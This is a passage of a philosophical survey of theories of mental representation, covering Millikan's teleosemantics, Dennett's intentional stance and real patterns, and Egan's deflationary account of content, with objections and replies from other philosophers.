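Several philosophers, including Shea, have answered this for Millikan by counting as part of the content only conditions that the animal doesn't require, and that don't Normally hold, when the signal is absent. Beavers need oxygen whether or not there has been a splash, so oxygen is not part of the content. This seems enough to exclude constant background conditions.

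Richard Hall and Karen Neander raise another objection, which is harder to answer. A frog that catches a fly gains nothing if the fly gives it a fatal disease, or if a crow standing nearby eats the frog. When snapping helped ancestral frogs, the food was healthy and there was no such crow. So perhaps the state that makes a frog snap means *there is food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and also rules out everything else that might have gone wrong. Counting only conditions specific to the signal doesn't obviously help, because whether this particular fly is infected matters only if the frog is going to eat it.

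Millikan replies by appealing to the state's producer, the frog's visual system. The state could have such a specific content only if the visual system had the function of producing states that match healthy food with no crow nearby. To have that function, the system would have to be sensitive to something reaching the frog's eyes that carries information about disease and crows. Millikan thinks nothing reaching the eyes carries such specific information. She seems to favour a similar answer about oxygen.

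In her 2017 book, Millikan argues that representations always carry natural information about their contents when they are Normally produced. Her notion of natural information is less demanding than Dretske's indication. Many readers had taken her to hold that the consumer alone determines content, an interpretation she rejects.

This reply may not solve the problem, and Manolo Martínez criticised it in 2013. The light reaching a frog's eyes carries information about food only because most of the small moving things around the frog are edible. If most of them are also free of disease, the same light carries information about healthy food nearly as well. Millikan would need a reason to say that the frog represents *food* rather than *healthy food*, other than that *food* sounds more natural.

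### The kimu

Paul Pietroski (1992) objects that Millikan's theory can give a state entirely wrong content. He imagines a colour-blind species called the kimu. One kimu has a mutation that lets it detect red. Seeing something red puts it in a brain state, B, which it enjoys, so it and its descendants climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because the kimu on the hill escape them.

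Millikan's procedure implies that B means that there are fewer snorf this way. The consumer is whatever takes the kimu up the hill in response to B, and selection favoured it because it kept them away from the snorf. The kimu survived because B corresponded to places without snorf, and seeing red did them no good in itself. On this account, nothing in a kimu's brain represents red, even though it seems obvious that B does and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red.

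Pietroski thought this was too much to accept. The kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

Millikan accepted the result in 2000. She argued that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it. A tortoise can have a perception that means *chow this way*, even though the food's being nutritious can't affect the tortoise's eyes. If representations could only be about their causes, animals could represent how things look but not what makes them worth approaching or avoiding.

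The red flag doesn't refute Millikan either, because she and Pietroski would both expect the kimu to walk towards it. Pietroski would say that the kimu correctly represent something red, and Millikan would say that they wrongly represent a place as safe.

Carolyn Price defended Millikan's answer in 2001, arguing that it makes better sense of what the kimu do, since avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill every morning than seeing something red. But seeing something red can also be a reason to climb a hill, as it is for people who go up to watch a sunrise, and it isn't obvious that the purpose of contents is to make behaviour look sensible. Neander and Schulte argue that Millikan's contents don't suit the science of perception. In mainstream theories of vision, an animal represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is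 good to eat.

The tortoise is a better case for Millikan than the kimu. A tortoise that follows its perception reaches the food and eats it, so food plays a part in its life beyond explaining why its ancestors survived. The snorf play no such part in the lives of the kimu. Someone could agree that a state can represent something invisible and still doubt that it can represent something the animal has no other way of dealing with.

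Withrington proposes a compromise for animal signals, in which what a signal represents must both benefit the receiver and be among the causes of the signalling. A similar rule for perception would stop B from representing the absence of snorf, because the absence of snorf doesn't cause B. But it wouldn't obviously make B represent red, because red is not what benefited the kimu. If content has to meet both conditions, B may not have any.

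## Dennett: content as part of a strategy of prediction

Dretske and Millikan both explain a state's content by its history. Daniel Dennett starts instead with someone trying to predict what a system will do. People predict one another all the time by working out what the other person believes and wants.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose Ann is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. Dennett describes three strategies, or stances, that she could use.

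From the physical stance, Ann would find out the computer's exact physical state and apply the laws of physics. This would work in principle even if the machine were broken, but she would never finish the calculation.

From the design stance, she would ignore the physics and assume that the computer works as its makers intended. If she had a copy of the program, she could work through it with pencil and paper and arrive at the same move. This would take less time than calculating from the physics, but it would still be impractical for a good chess program. Her prediction could be wrong if the machine were damaged, for example by spilled coffee.

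From the intentional stance, she would treat the computer as a rational agent.

1. She works out what it ought to believe, given the pieces on the board. It ought to believe that it can take her knight, and that doing so would cost it a rook.
2. She works out what it ought to want. It ought to want to win, and so to keep its rook.
3. She predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs. It will leave the knight alone.

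This takes her a few seconds. She often can't narrow the options to one move, but Dennett estimates in *Real Patterns* (1991) that someone using the intentional stance can usually eliminate ninety per cent of the legal moves.

The same steps work on people. The main rule for step 1 is to attribute to a person all the truths that are relevant to their interests and that their experience has made available to them. A man who watched someone load a gun believes that it is loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from a friend who is usually honest, and that explanation will involve many true beliefs. So Dennett expects most of anyone's beliefs to be true, while Millikan can allow that a signal is nearly always false.

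This also suggests how Dennett could deal with Joan, who sees a fox at dusk and thinks there is a cat in the garden. If she goes out with a bowl of cat food, the belief that there is a cat explains why. The belief that there is a cat or a small fox predicts her behaviour less well, since she has no wish to feed foxes. The interpretation that best predicts what she does is therefore that she believes there is a cat, and this belief is false because the animal is a fox.

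### What it takes to be a believer

Dennett claims that a believer is any system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". On his view, to have a particular belief is to be a system whose behavior is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

An obvious worry is that this view counts everything as having beliefs. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing by treating the lectern this way, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the intentional stance lets us make predictions that we could not practically make otherwise.

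But that seems to make belief depend on how clever the predictor is. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the physical stance. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so perhaps we have beliefs only relative to predictors as limited as ourselves.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they also saw him as someone who wants to buy shares, they wouldn't notice that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

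In another example, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. The human overhears Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating a huge number of events, including a near-collision five miles away. If the Martian didn't know about beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to it.

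We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that how well it would work is objective. Critics still charge that his view makes content depend on the observer. His fullest defence is an account of what makes any pattern real.

### The real-patterns test

Dennett printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black, which gives five black squares. It then added random noise to each rectangle at rates from 1 to 50 per cent. In some rectangles the squares are obvious, and in one they can't be seen.

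The least efficient way to send one of these rectangles is to list every dot, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that nobody could describe more briefly than by listing it.

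Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the five squares and 10 more to say how many dots are wrong. The sender must then say which dots those are. The sender could give the position of each wrong dot, which takes 10 bits per dot. A better method is to number all the possible ways of choosing that many dots from 900 and send the number assigned to the actual set of wrong dots.

| Wrong dots | Total bits, giving each position | Total bits, numbering the combinations |
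|---|---|---|
| 9 | 150 | 130 |
| 90 | 960 | 478 |
| 300 | 3,060 | 881 |
| 450 | 4,560 | 955 |

With 90 wrong dots, the first method takes more bits than the bit map, but the pattern is still real because the second method takes fewer. With 300 wrong dots, the squares save only 19 bits. With 450, they save nothing, and the pattern is gone, even though the same program produced the rectangle.

To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are on, and be off otherwise. Someone could in principle build a chess computer out of these cells. It would need about ten trillion of them, and at one millimetre per cell the screen would be about three kilometres across.

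All three stances can predict what this machine will do. Someone could apply Conway's rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, follow the program, or work out White's best move and so have a good idea of which cells will light up. The last method can go wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

This supports what Dennett calls mild realism about beliefs. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity summarises real forces, so it isn't an arbitrary invention, even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open. Jerry Fodor is a stronger realist, who treats beliefs as sentence-like structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a better pattern and do away with beliefs altogether.

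Dennett has not always sounded even mildly realist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs do not exist, although we can't do without talk of them. By 1991 he was happy to let others decide whether to call him a realist.

The test is convincing for dots because everybody agrees on what the data are. Nobody has done the count for a human life, which would require first choosing what to record. A record of muscle movements might favour different patterns from a record of actions such as buying shares. Even without that count, the stockbroker and the chess machine are good reasons to think the saving would be huge on any sensible choice.

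The test also allows two patterns to be real in the same data. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. The two mostly agree, but Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right in that case, but Jones may have been right in just as many others, and each can treat their own failures as noise. Dennett concludes that there might be no fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

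Dennett's example shows only that such a tie is possible, not that it occurs for any actual person. In 1981 he thought that radically different but equally good interpretations were a practically negligible possibility for human beings, because so much behaviour has to fit. The two claims are compatible, since Brown and Jones differ less radically.

### Beliefs belong to the whole system

Ann attributed beliefs to the computer, not to its memory chips, and she could do so without knowing whether anything inside it stands for her knight. Dennett thinks that in general we should first find a system on which the intentional stance works, and only then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. An internal state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system.

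The whole system can make content more or less specific. A thermostat's mechanism, for example, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments. So all the thermostat can believe is that something or other is too low, rather than that the room is too cold.

Suppose engineers give the thermostat a camera that can spot shivering people, enough geographical information to predict cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer jobs that the device could do without being reorganised internally. In the end, controlling the temperature of a room is practically the only one left, and Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat. On this account, no single addition turns it into a believer, and human beings differ from thermostats in degree, although the difference is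 vast.

Fodor thought that attributing beliefs to people predicts their behavior so well because the brain contains a matching sentence for each belief. Dennett took this seriously in 1981 because the brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, and language was the only model anyone had of a system that can do this with limited means. But he insisted that Fodor's hypothesis was separate from the intentional stance and could be false even if the stance worked perfectly.

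Dennett later illustrated this with more black dots, which he scattered so that they clustered around five points in each row, with no sharp edges anywhere. He then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. After enough repetitions, the picture looked much like the five black squares, although nothing in the process specified a square. He suggests that beliefs may likewise seem to have sharp boundaries because people have to express them in separate words, and that the brain processes behind them may have no such boundaries.

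So on Dennett's view, someone could know exactly what a system believes without being able to point to the part that carries the belief. A researcher could also find an internal state that varies reliably with some property, yet the system might have no beliefs about that property because the state does nothing to guide its behaviour.

### The coin detector

Many philosophers hold that thoughts have original meaning and that machines have only derived meaning, which people give them. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) argues against original meaning using the example of a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Dennett recalls that Fodor had dismissed the example as irrelevant because the machine has only derived meaning.

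1. A coin detector in an American drinks machine goes into a certain state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. A good enough fake also produces Q. Q means *quarter*, and accepting the fake is a mistake, only because the people who make and use the detector want it for quarters.
2. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If the owner of a drinks franchise in Panama chooses the detector to accept them, Q means *quarter-balboa*, and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake.
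3. Nothing inside the detector has changed. What Q means depends on what people selected the detector to do, and there is no deeper fact about what it really means.
4. Natural selection selected our internal states for what they did, much as the franchise owner selected the detector.
5. So what our states mean depends on what natural selection selected them to do, and there is no deeper fact about what they really mean.

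To support step 4, Dennett imagines someone who wants to live until 2401 and hibernates inside a robot that has to keep her safe for four centuries. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It might take up projects that harm her. Anyone who thinks machines have only derived meaning must say that all the robot's meaning derives from its designer's purposes. But Richard Dawkins had described human beings as survival machines for their genes, so our position looks the same as the robot's.

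The robot's case differs from ours because its designer has thoughts and natural selection has none. If original meaning is meaning that no thinker gave to a state, our thoughts have it even on Dennett's account. Dennett comes close to accepting this when he says that if anything has original meaning, it is natural selection, and he welcomes the result that meaning comes from a process that represents nothing. To that extent, the dispute is about what "original" means.

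The claim that there is no deeper fact is more substantial, and it doesn't follow from the dependence on selection alone. The history of selection contains many facts that nobody recorded. Dennett accepts that selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for their rhythm, so he needs cases where the history contains no such fact.

One of Dennett's examples is that many animals, from fish to humans, are especially sensitive to shapes that are symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. The state that detects it might therefore mean *vertical symmetry*, *someone is looking at you*, or *a predator, rival or mate is here*. Dennett thinks we can support an answer by asking what the detector is useful for, but when the evidence supports several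 answers equally well, none of them is the real one.

Dennett shares much of this view with teleosemanticists. He counts Millikan as an ally and agrees with her that the first coin in Panama produces a state that means *quarter-balboa* only if someone selected the detector for that job. If the detector arrived there by accident, its first state means nothing. They also agree that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean.

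Dretske, who was less of an ally, told Dennett that someone could build a machine that acquired original meaning by learning, but not one that had it from the moment it was made. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state a definite function, natural selection can do the same for innate states over many generations. He also borrowed Fodor's objection that no clear moment marks the end of the learning period. Dretske needs such a moment because a wrong response before it helps determine what the state will mean, and only a later one counts as a mistake. Dennett's point about innate states seems right, and it is close to Millikan's view.

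Unlike both of them, Dennett thinks that the best guide to a thing's function is often what it is good at now, not its history of selection. If someone tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, he sees no need for a single right answer about what it is for. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about the coin detector, which is equally good at detecting quarters in both countries, but whose function changes only when it is chosen for a new job.

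### Block's lookup table

If predictable behaviour is all there is to having beliefs, how a system produces that behaviour shouldn't matter. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it does matter. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, but his argument is also a problem for Dennett's theory.

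Block imagines programmers who write down every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might base these replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the whole list.

1. The user types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The user types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.
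4. It continues like this until the hour is over.

The machine can answer anything as sensibly as Aunt Bertha could, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. He compares the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but the person copying the moves need not understand chess. Block also argues that programmers could in principle extend the list from typed sentences to everything a robot might see and do.

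Using the intentional stance, we could predict the machine's replies just as well as Aunt Bertha's, so the machine seems to be a believer on Dennett's definition.

"True Believers" contains an answer to Block, although Dennett doesn't mention him there. He argues that his test, which looks superficial, severely constrains what goes on inside a believer. As the number of situations a system must handle grows, the number of possible combinations explodes. No real system can store a response to each combination, so anything that passes the test must have general and efficient ways of working out what to do.

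Block's own figures strongly support this point. He assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. He notes that the programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with one prepared reply to each remark. If the user types half of the 100 sentences, the tree still has about 10^750 branches.

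So a real system that keeps up a sensible conversation about anything is not a lookup table of this kind, and its behaviour is good evidence of something richer inside. This fits Dennett's defence of Alan Turing's conversational test for machines. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he says that thinking should be observable, if indirectly, through its effects.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are defining intelligence, not merely saying how to detect it. He also anticipates an amended definition that requires an intelligent system to produce sensible replies without a combinatorial explosion. He points out that accepting this definition would concede his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing.

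*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the problem lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Dennett can't easily say the same if the machine's replies are as predictable as a person's. He could instead accept that the machine would have beliefs. The real-patterns test even supports this, because a description of Aunt Bertha's character would be far shorter than the list of conversations. He also can't object that the pattern comes from the programmers, since he thinks our own meaning comes from natural selection.

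That would be consistent, but it is hard to believe of a machine that only matches strings of letters. The combinatorial explosion makes Dennett's test reliable for the systems we are ever likely to meet, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that passing the test is all there is to being a believer.

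## Egan: content as an informal description of a computation

Dennett tests for beliefs by looking at behaviour, so a system's inner workings matter only indirectly, whereas Egan starts with the inner workings. She accepts that the structures cognitive scientists find in the brain are real. But when scientists say that a structure represents something, such as an edge or a face, she treats this as a gloss they add for their own purposes.

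Egan set out the view in "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014) and expanded it in a book, *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She makes three claims in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*:

1. Treating a state as a representation doesn't require a special relation between the state and what it represents.
2. Content isn't essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
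3. People always attribute content for some purpose.

This puts her at odds with Dretske and Millikan, who looked for a natural relation that gives a state its content. Egan told a reader of the Brains Blog's *Symposium* on her book that a thought's causal connections with Paris can be reasons for interpreting it as being about Paris. But she doesn't think any of these connections is enough to determine the thought's content without the interpreter's purposes.

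### Adding and finding edges

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan splits the mapping for her adding machine into two functions. A realization function groups the machine's physical states by what they do, for example treating every voltage close to 2 volts as the same state. These groups are the vehicles. An interpretation function then pairs the vehicles with numbers.

Egan calls these numbers mathematical content. A mechanism's inputs represent the numbers that go into the function it computes, and its outputs represent the results.

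Her main example from the brain is David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. An early part of the visual system takes the intensity of light at each point of the image on the retina and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. This means that it smooths the image, by blending each point with its neighbours, and then measures how the slope of the intensity changes. Here is a simplified version for one row of eight points:

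| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After smoothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in slope | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothed value is half of a point's own intensity plus a quarter of each neighbour's. For point 4, that is 5 + 2.5 + 12.5 = 20. The change in slope is the sum of the two neighbouring smoothed values minus twice the point's own smoothed value. For point 4, that is 10 + 40 − 40 = 10. The change in slope switches from positive to negative between points 4 and 5. Marr called such a switch a zero-crossing, and it marks the place where the light changes sharply.

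This arithmetic is not about the edges of objects. Egan points out that the same mechanism could process sounds, and she thinks each of the senses may well have such a mechanism. Even in vision, the jump from 10 to 50 could come from the border of an object, a shadow or a change of paint. The computation helps an animal to see only because, in the animal's surroundings, sharp changes in intensity that show up in the same place at several scales usually come from something physically significant, such as the boundary of an object.

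Egan finds the same separation in a theory of how people reach for things. In this theory, part of the motor system subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (40, 30), the hand has to move 30 across and 10 up. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure are, relative to the home port, can set a course with the same subtraction, so hands and cups, like edges, are not part of the mathematics.

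### The theory and the gloss

Egan divides what scientists tell us about a mechanism into the theory proper and the gloss. For edge detection, the theory proper consists of:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
- the algorithm by which it computes this function
- the structures that the algorithm works on, and the processes that change them
- the way neurons realise these structures and processes
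- facts about the animal's normal surroundings, including which conditions regularly go with which internal states.

She calls the last item the ecological component. The claim that one of the structures represents an edge belongs to the gloss. Egan argues that the theory proper is enough to explain how the animal manages to see, because it explains why computing this function works in these surroundings.

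Scientists still need the gloss because they set out to explain an ability that everyone describes in terms of content, such as seeing where things are. A theory about smoothing functions and neurons doesn't obviously explain that ability. Egan calls content the "connective tissue" between the theory and the ability. She draws a comparison with biology, where an explanation of life in terms of carbon chemistry can seem to leave out life itself. Someone has to show how the chemistry explains it.

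The gloss also lets us say that a mechanism has made a mistake. In dim light, a shadow may produce the state that an edge usually produces. The mechanism is still computing the same function, but the animal fails to see where things are, so we say that the mechanism has mistaken a shadow for an edge. Egan takes the standard of correctness from the ability that scientists are trying to explain, whereas Dretske and Millikan take it from what happened in the past.

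Glosses also help students keep track of a process with many stages. A researcher who hasn't yet found a structure can use a gloss such as "edge detector" as a temporary name and a guide to what to look for.

Egan uses a story to show how much content depends on these purposes. A mechanism called Visua computes how far away things are, and its states correlate with edges. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, which helps the animals there see where things are. A popular textbook's author has written that Visua represents edges. The publisher wants a single edition for both planets, so the author invents the word "edgedow", which covers both edges and shadows, and writes that Visua represents edgedows. Sales on Earth collapse because readers now need an appendix to learn how edgedows relate to the edges they were curious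 about.

For Egan, *edgedow* is scientifically as respectable a content as *edge*, and theorists choose *edge* because it suits readers on Earth. The story shows that the computation alone doesn't fix the content, since the computation is the same on both planets. Teleosemanticists already accept this, because they also appeal to history. Visua's ancestors helped animals by keeping track of edges and its twin's by keeping track of shadows, and neither history depends on what suits readers. Similarly, Orlandi (2026) argues in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that a state may have a genuine meaning in one system even if it might have meant something else in another. The same kind of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where it is. Egan also needs to argue that natural facts leave several candidate contents even within a single system.

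### Real vehicles

Egan differs from Dennett most clearly over vehicles, the internal structures that carry content. Ann could attribute beliefs to the chess computer without knowing anything about its memory. Egan holds that a theory posits representations only if it identifies their vehicles and specifies what they cause. A pattern of activation in an artificial neural network could be such a vehicle. She believes vehicles are as real as anything else in a well-confirmed science. Molecular biologists group stretches of chemistry together as genes because of the proteins they help to make, and ignore many other chemical differences between them. Genes are still real, and they helped to make proteins before anyone described them.

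This is also why she rejects fictionalism, the view that mental representations are useful fictions. Vehicles have effects, which fictional objects can't have. At the other extreme, she rejects the robust realism of philosophers such as Fodor, who hold that mental states have their contents essentially and that some natural relation determines those contents. Noam Chomsky's view is closer to hers. He regards talk of "representing an edge" as informal presentation that isn't part of the theory. Egan agrees, but thinks he underrates such talk, because without it nobody could tell that the theory explains an ability to see.

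Bayesian models of perception, which treat the brain as estimating probabilities, pose a problem for Egan's insistence on vehicles. Michael Rescorla objects that these models sort mental states by what they are about, for example as estimates of an object's shape, so content seems to be part of the theory. Egan replies that the models don't yet specify any internal structures or how these interact, so it is too early to tell whether content will stay in the theory once they do. She concedes that, until then, modellers can describe the states only by their content. So at least for now, some scientific explanations of perception need content.

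### Ordinary beliefs

Egan extends her account from brain science to everyday talk about beliefs, which she compares to measurement. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we locate its temperature on a scale without implying that the room contains a number. Similarly, when we say that Ella believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out whatever state makes her take an umbrella. Unlike Fodor, Egan doesn't take this to imply that there is a sentence in Ella's head.

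Orlandi finds the comparison illuminating but incomplete. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, and it isn't clear what the equivalent choice would be for beliefs. Orlandi also asks why the words "it is raining" pick out a state that leads people to carry umbrellas rather than one that leads to uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the state represents rain. Egan can answer that rain usually causes the state and that the state causes behaviour suited to rain. That answer seems good enough for rain, but a similar one would be harder to give for a belief about Napoleon or about something that doesn't exist.

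Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, accepts much of what Egan says about science but not what she concludes about ordinary thought. Egan writes that notions such as representation will eventually drop out of any naturalistic explanation of our abilities. Chirimuuta replies that scientists seeking such explanations look only for causes from the start, so the absence of content from their explanations doesn't show that beliefs lack it.

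In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that anyone has to choose between science and common sense. Everyday psychology deals with both causes and reasons, because people use it to predict one another and to hold one another to standards of rationality. Egan clearly doesn't want to get rid of beliefs, but her third claim still implies that what a person believes depends partly on somebody's purposes in describing them. This kind of dependence is easy to accept for a structure in the visual system but harder to accept for Fred, who seems to believe that there is beer in the fridge whatever anyone is trying to explain.

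### Whether the computation is independent of content

Egan's position requires that scientists can say what a mechanism computes without first deciding what its states are about. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, challenges this with an electrical gate that has two inputs and one output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
| Low voltage | High voltage | High voltage |
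| High voltage | Low voltage | High voltage |
| High voltage | High voltage | High voltage |

If a high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so this is an OR gate. If a low voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the same gate is an AND gate.

Shagrir then connects the gate to a mechanical arm with pressure sensors on its left and right. If pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves when there is pressure on either side, and OR explains this. If pressure instead produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains this. Shagrir concludes that what the gate computes depends on what its voltages represent. If that is right and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

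In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the two cases differ causally, in how the arm behaves at different voltages. We can describe that difference without saying what represents what.

Egan seems right that the wiring explains everything the arm does. But the wiring doesn't completely settle which function the gate computes. In the OR case, the arm stays still only if there is no pressure on the left and no pressure on the right. If 1 stands for no pressure and for staying still, the gate computes AND. Both descriptions are true, and we prefer OR because we are more interested in when the arm moves. Egan can accept this, since she already says that even mathematical content has a practical rationale. But then her realism is about the causal organisation, and the mathematics is closer to the gloss than her division suggests.

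The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* raises a different objection to the reality of the computation. Marr's function assumes infinite precision and no random noise, but real neurons are noisy and have limited precision, so strictly speaking they don't compute it. This standard seems too demanding. Small random errors would change every number in the last row of the edge-detection table, but the big swing from 10 to −10 would still be in the same place. In a Brains Blog comment, Egan asked whether the objection was also meant to cover artificial systems. It would have less force there, since computers do arithmetic with very little noise.

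Mace and Roskies argue that the problem arises earlier, when neuroscientists look for vehicles. A brain contains an enormous number of signals, and nothing marks which ones are important. Researchers look for a signal that varies with something they take to be its content, such as the appearance of a cue, and then revise their ideas about the signal and its content together. They may begin by counting how often a cell fires and later decide that the timing matters, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Since content guides the search at every stage, Mace and Roskies think it is arbitrary to leave content out of the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles as well as content, or a realist about content. William Ramsey had argued in *Defending Representation Realism* that views like hers either misdescribe scientific practice or turn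 out to be versions of a rival view.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, distinguishes content from the experimental variable that researchers correlate with a signal. If a cell's firing correlates with a cue, the relation between them is usually causal, and she includes it in the theory. She leaves out the further step of choosing the cue, out of everything connected with the firing, as what the cell represents. She accepts that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content essential to the vehicle. Similarly, geneticists often find a gene by looking for the cause of a disease, but the gene would exist even if nobody had developed the disease.

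This is a good reply as long as causal facts can pick out the vehicle, and often they can. To find out whether timing matters, an experimenter could change the timing of a cell's firing without changing the rate, and see whether the animal behaves differently. Timing might turn out to matter for one ability and rate for another, so that the vehicle depends on which ability the researcher is studying. Even then, the brain would determine the vehicle for whichever ability the researcher chose.

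### Whether content explains anything

Egan holds that content would belong in the theory only if scientists used it to tell states apart and if a natural relation determined it. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts both conditions but argues, against Egan, that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks on pictures of 200 faces and found the 25 combinations of shape features, such as hairline and face width, that account for most of the differences in shape. They added 25 more for appearance, such as skin colour and texture, so 50 numbers describe each face. Each face cell also has 50 numbers, which describe how strongly it responds to each feature. The cell takes a dot product, multiplying each of the face's numbers by its own corresponding number and adding up the results.

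If a face were described by only one number for shape and one for appearance, it might be (3, 5). A shape cell with the numbers (1, 0) would respond with 3, and an appearance cell with the numbers (0, 1) would respond with 5. Heemskerk argues that because both cells take a dot product, they compute the same function, and that Chang and Tsao can tell them apart only by what they represent.

An obvious reply is that the cells contain different numbers and so compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that we can learn nothing about face recognition from the numbers until we know which feature each one goes with. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about which features go with which cells. She could say that "shape cell" is a convenient name for a cell that responds to shape, and that this response is what explains face recognition.

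Heemskerk's argument about the second condition is stronger. Neuroscientists can sometimes extract more information from a cell's firing than the rest of the brain can. For example, Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that only some of the information they could decode from brain activity was related to behaviour. Heemskerk proposes that a cell represents only what the rest of the brain can decode from it. What a cell represents would then be a fact about the brain that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces very accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the macaque's brain decodes this activity in the same way.

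The proposal rules out many contents without appealing to anyone's purposes, but it may not rule out enough. The shape of a face and the shape of its image on the retina could supply the same numbers, and the rest of the brain would then decode them in the same way. Heemskerk thinks some indeterminacy is harmless, and that content need only be as definite as anything else scientists can test.

Nicholas Shea reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In his replies on *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he argues that content has a distinctive role in explanation, because correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. Egan thinks that reliable correlations between internal states and the world can explain this on their own. Shea objects that they explain only how an animal reliably produces an outcome, not why that outcome counts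 as a success. A rat that runs through wet sand to some food reliably reaches the food and also reliably leaves footprints, and correlations don't explain why only reaching the food counts as a success.

Egan would say that finding food counts because researchers want to explain how rats find food. Shea answers that finding food caused the rat to learn the route, whereas leaving footprints didn't. The same fact also helps to fix the content of the rat's internal states. Suppose one of these states occurs when the rat is at a certain place in a maze, where there happens to be a black dot on the floor. Going left led to food because the rat was at that place, and the dot made no difference, so the state represents the place rather than the dot.

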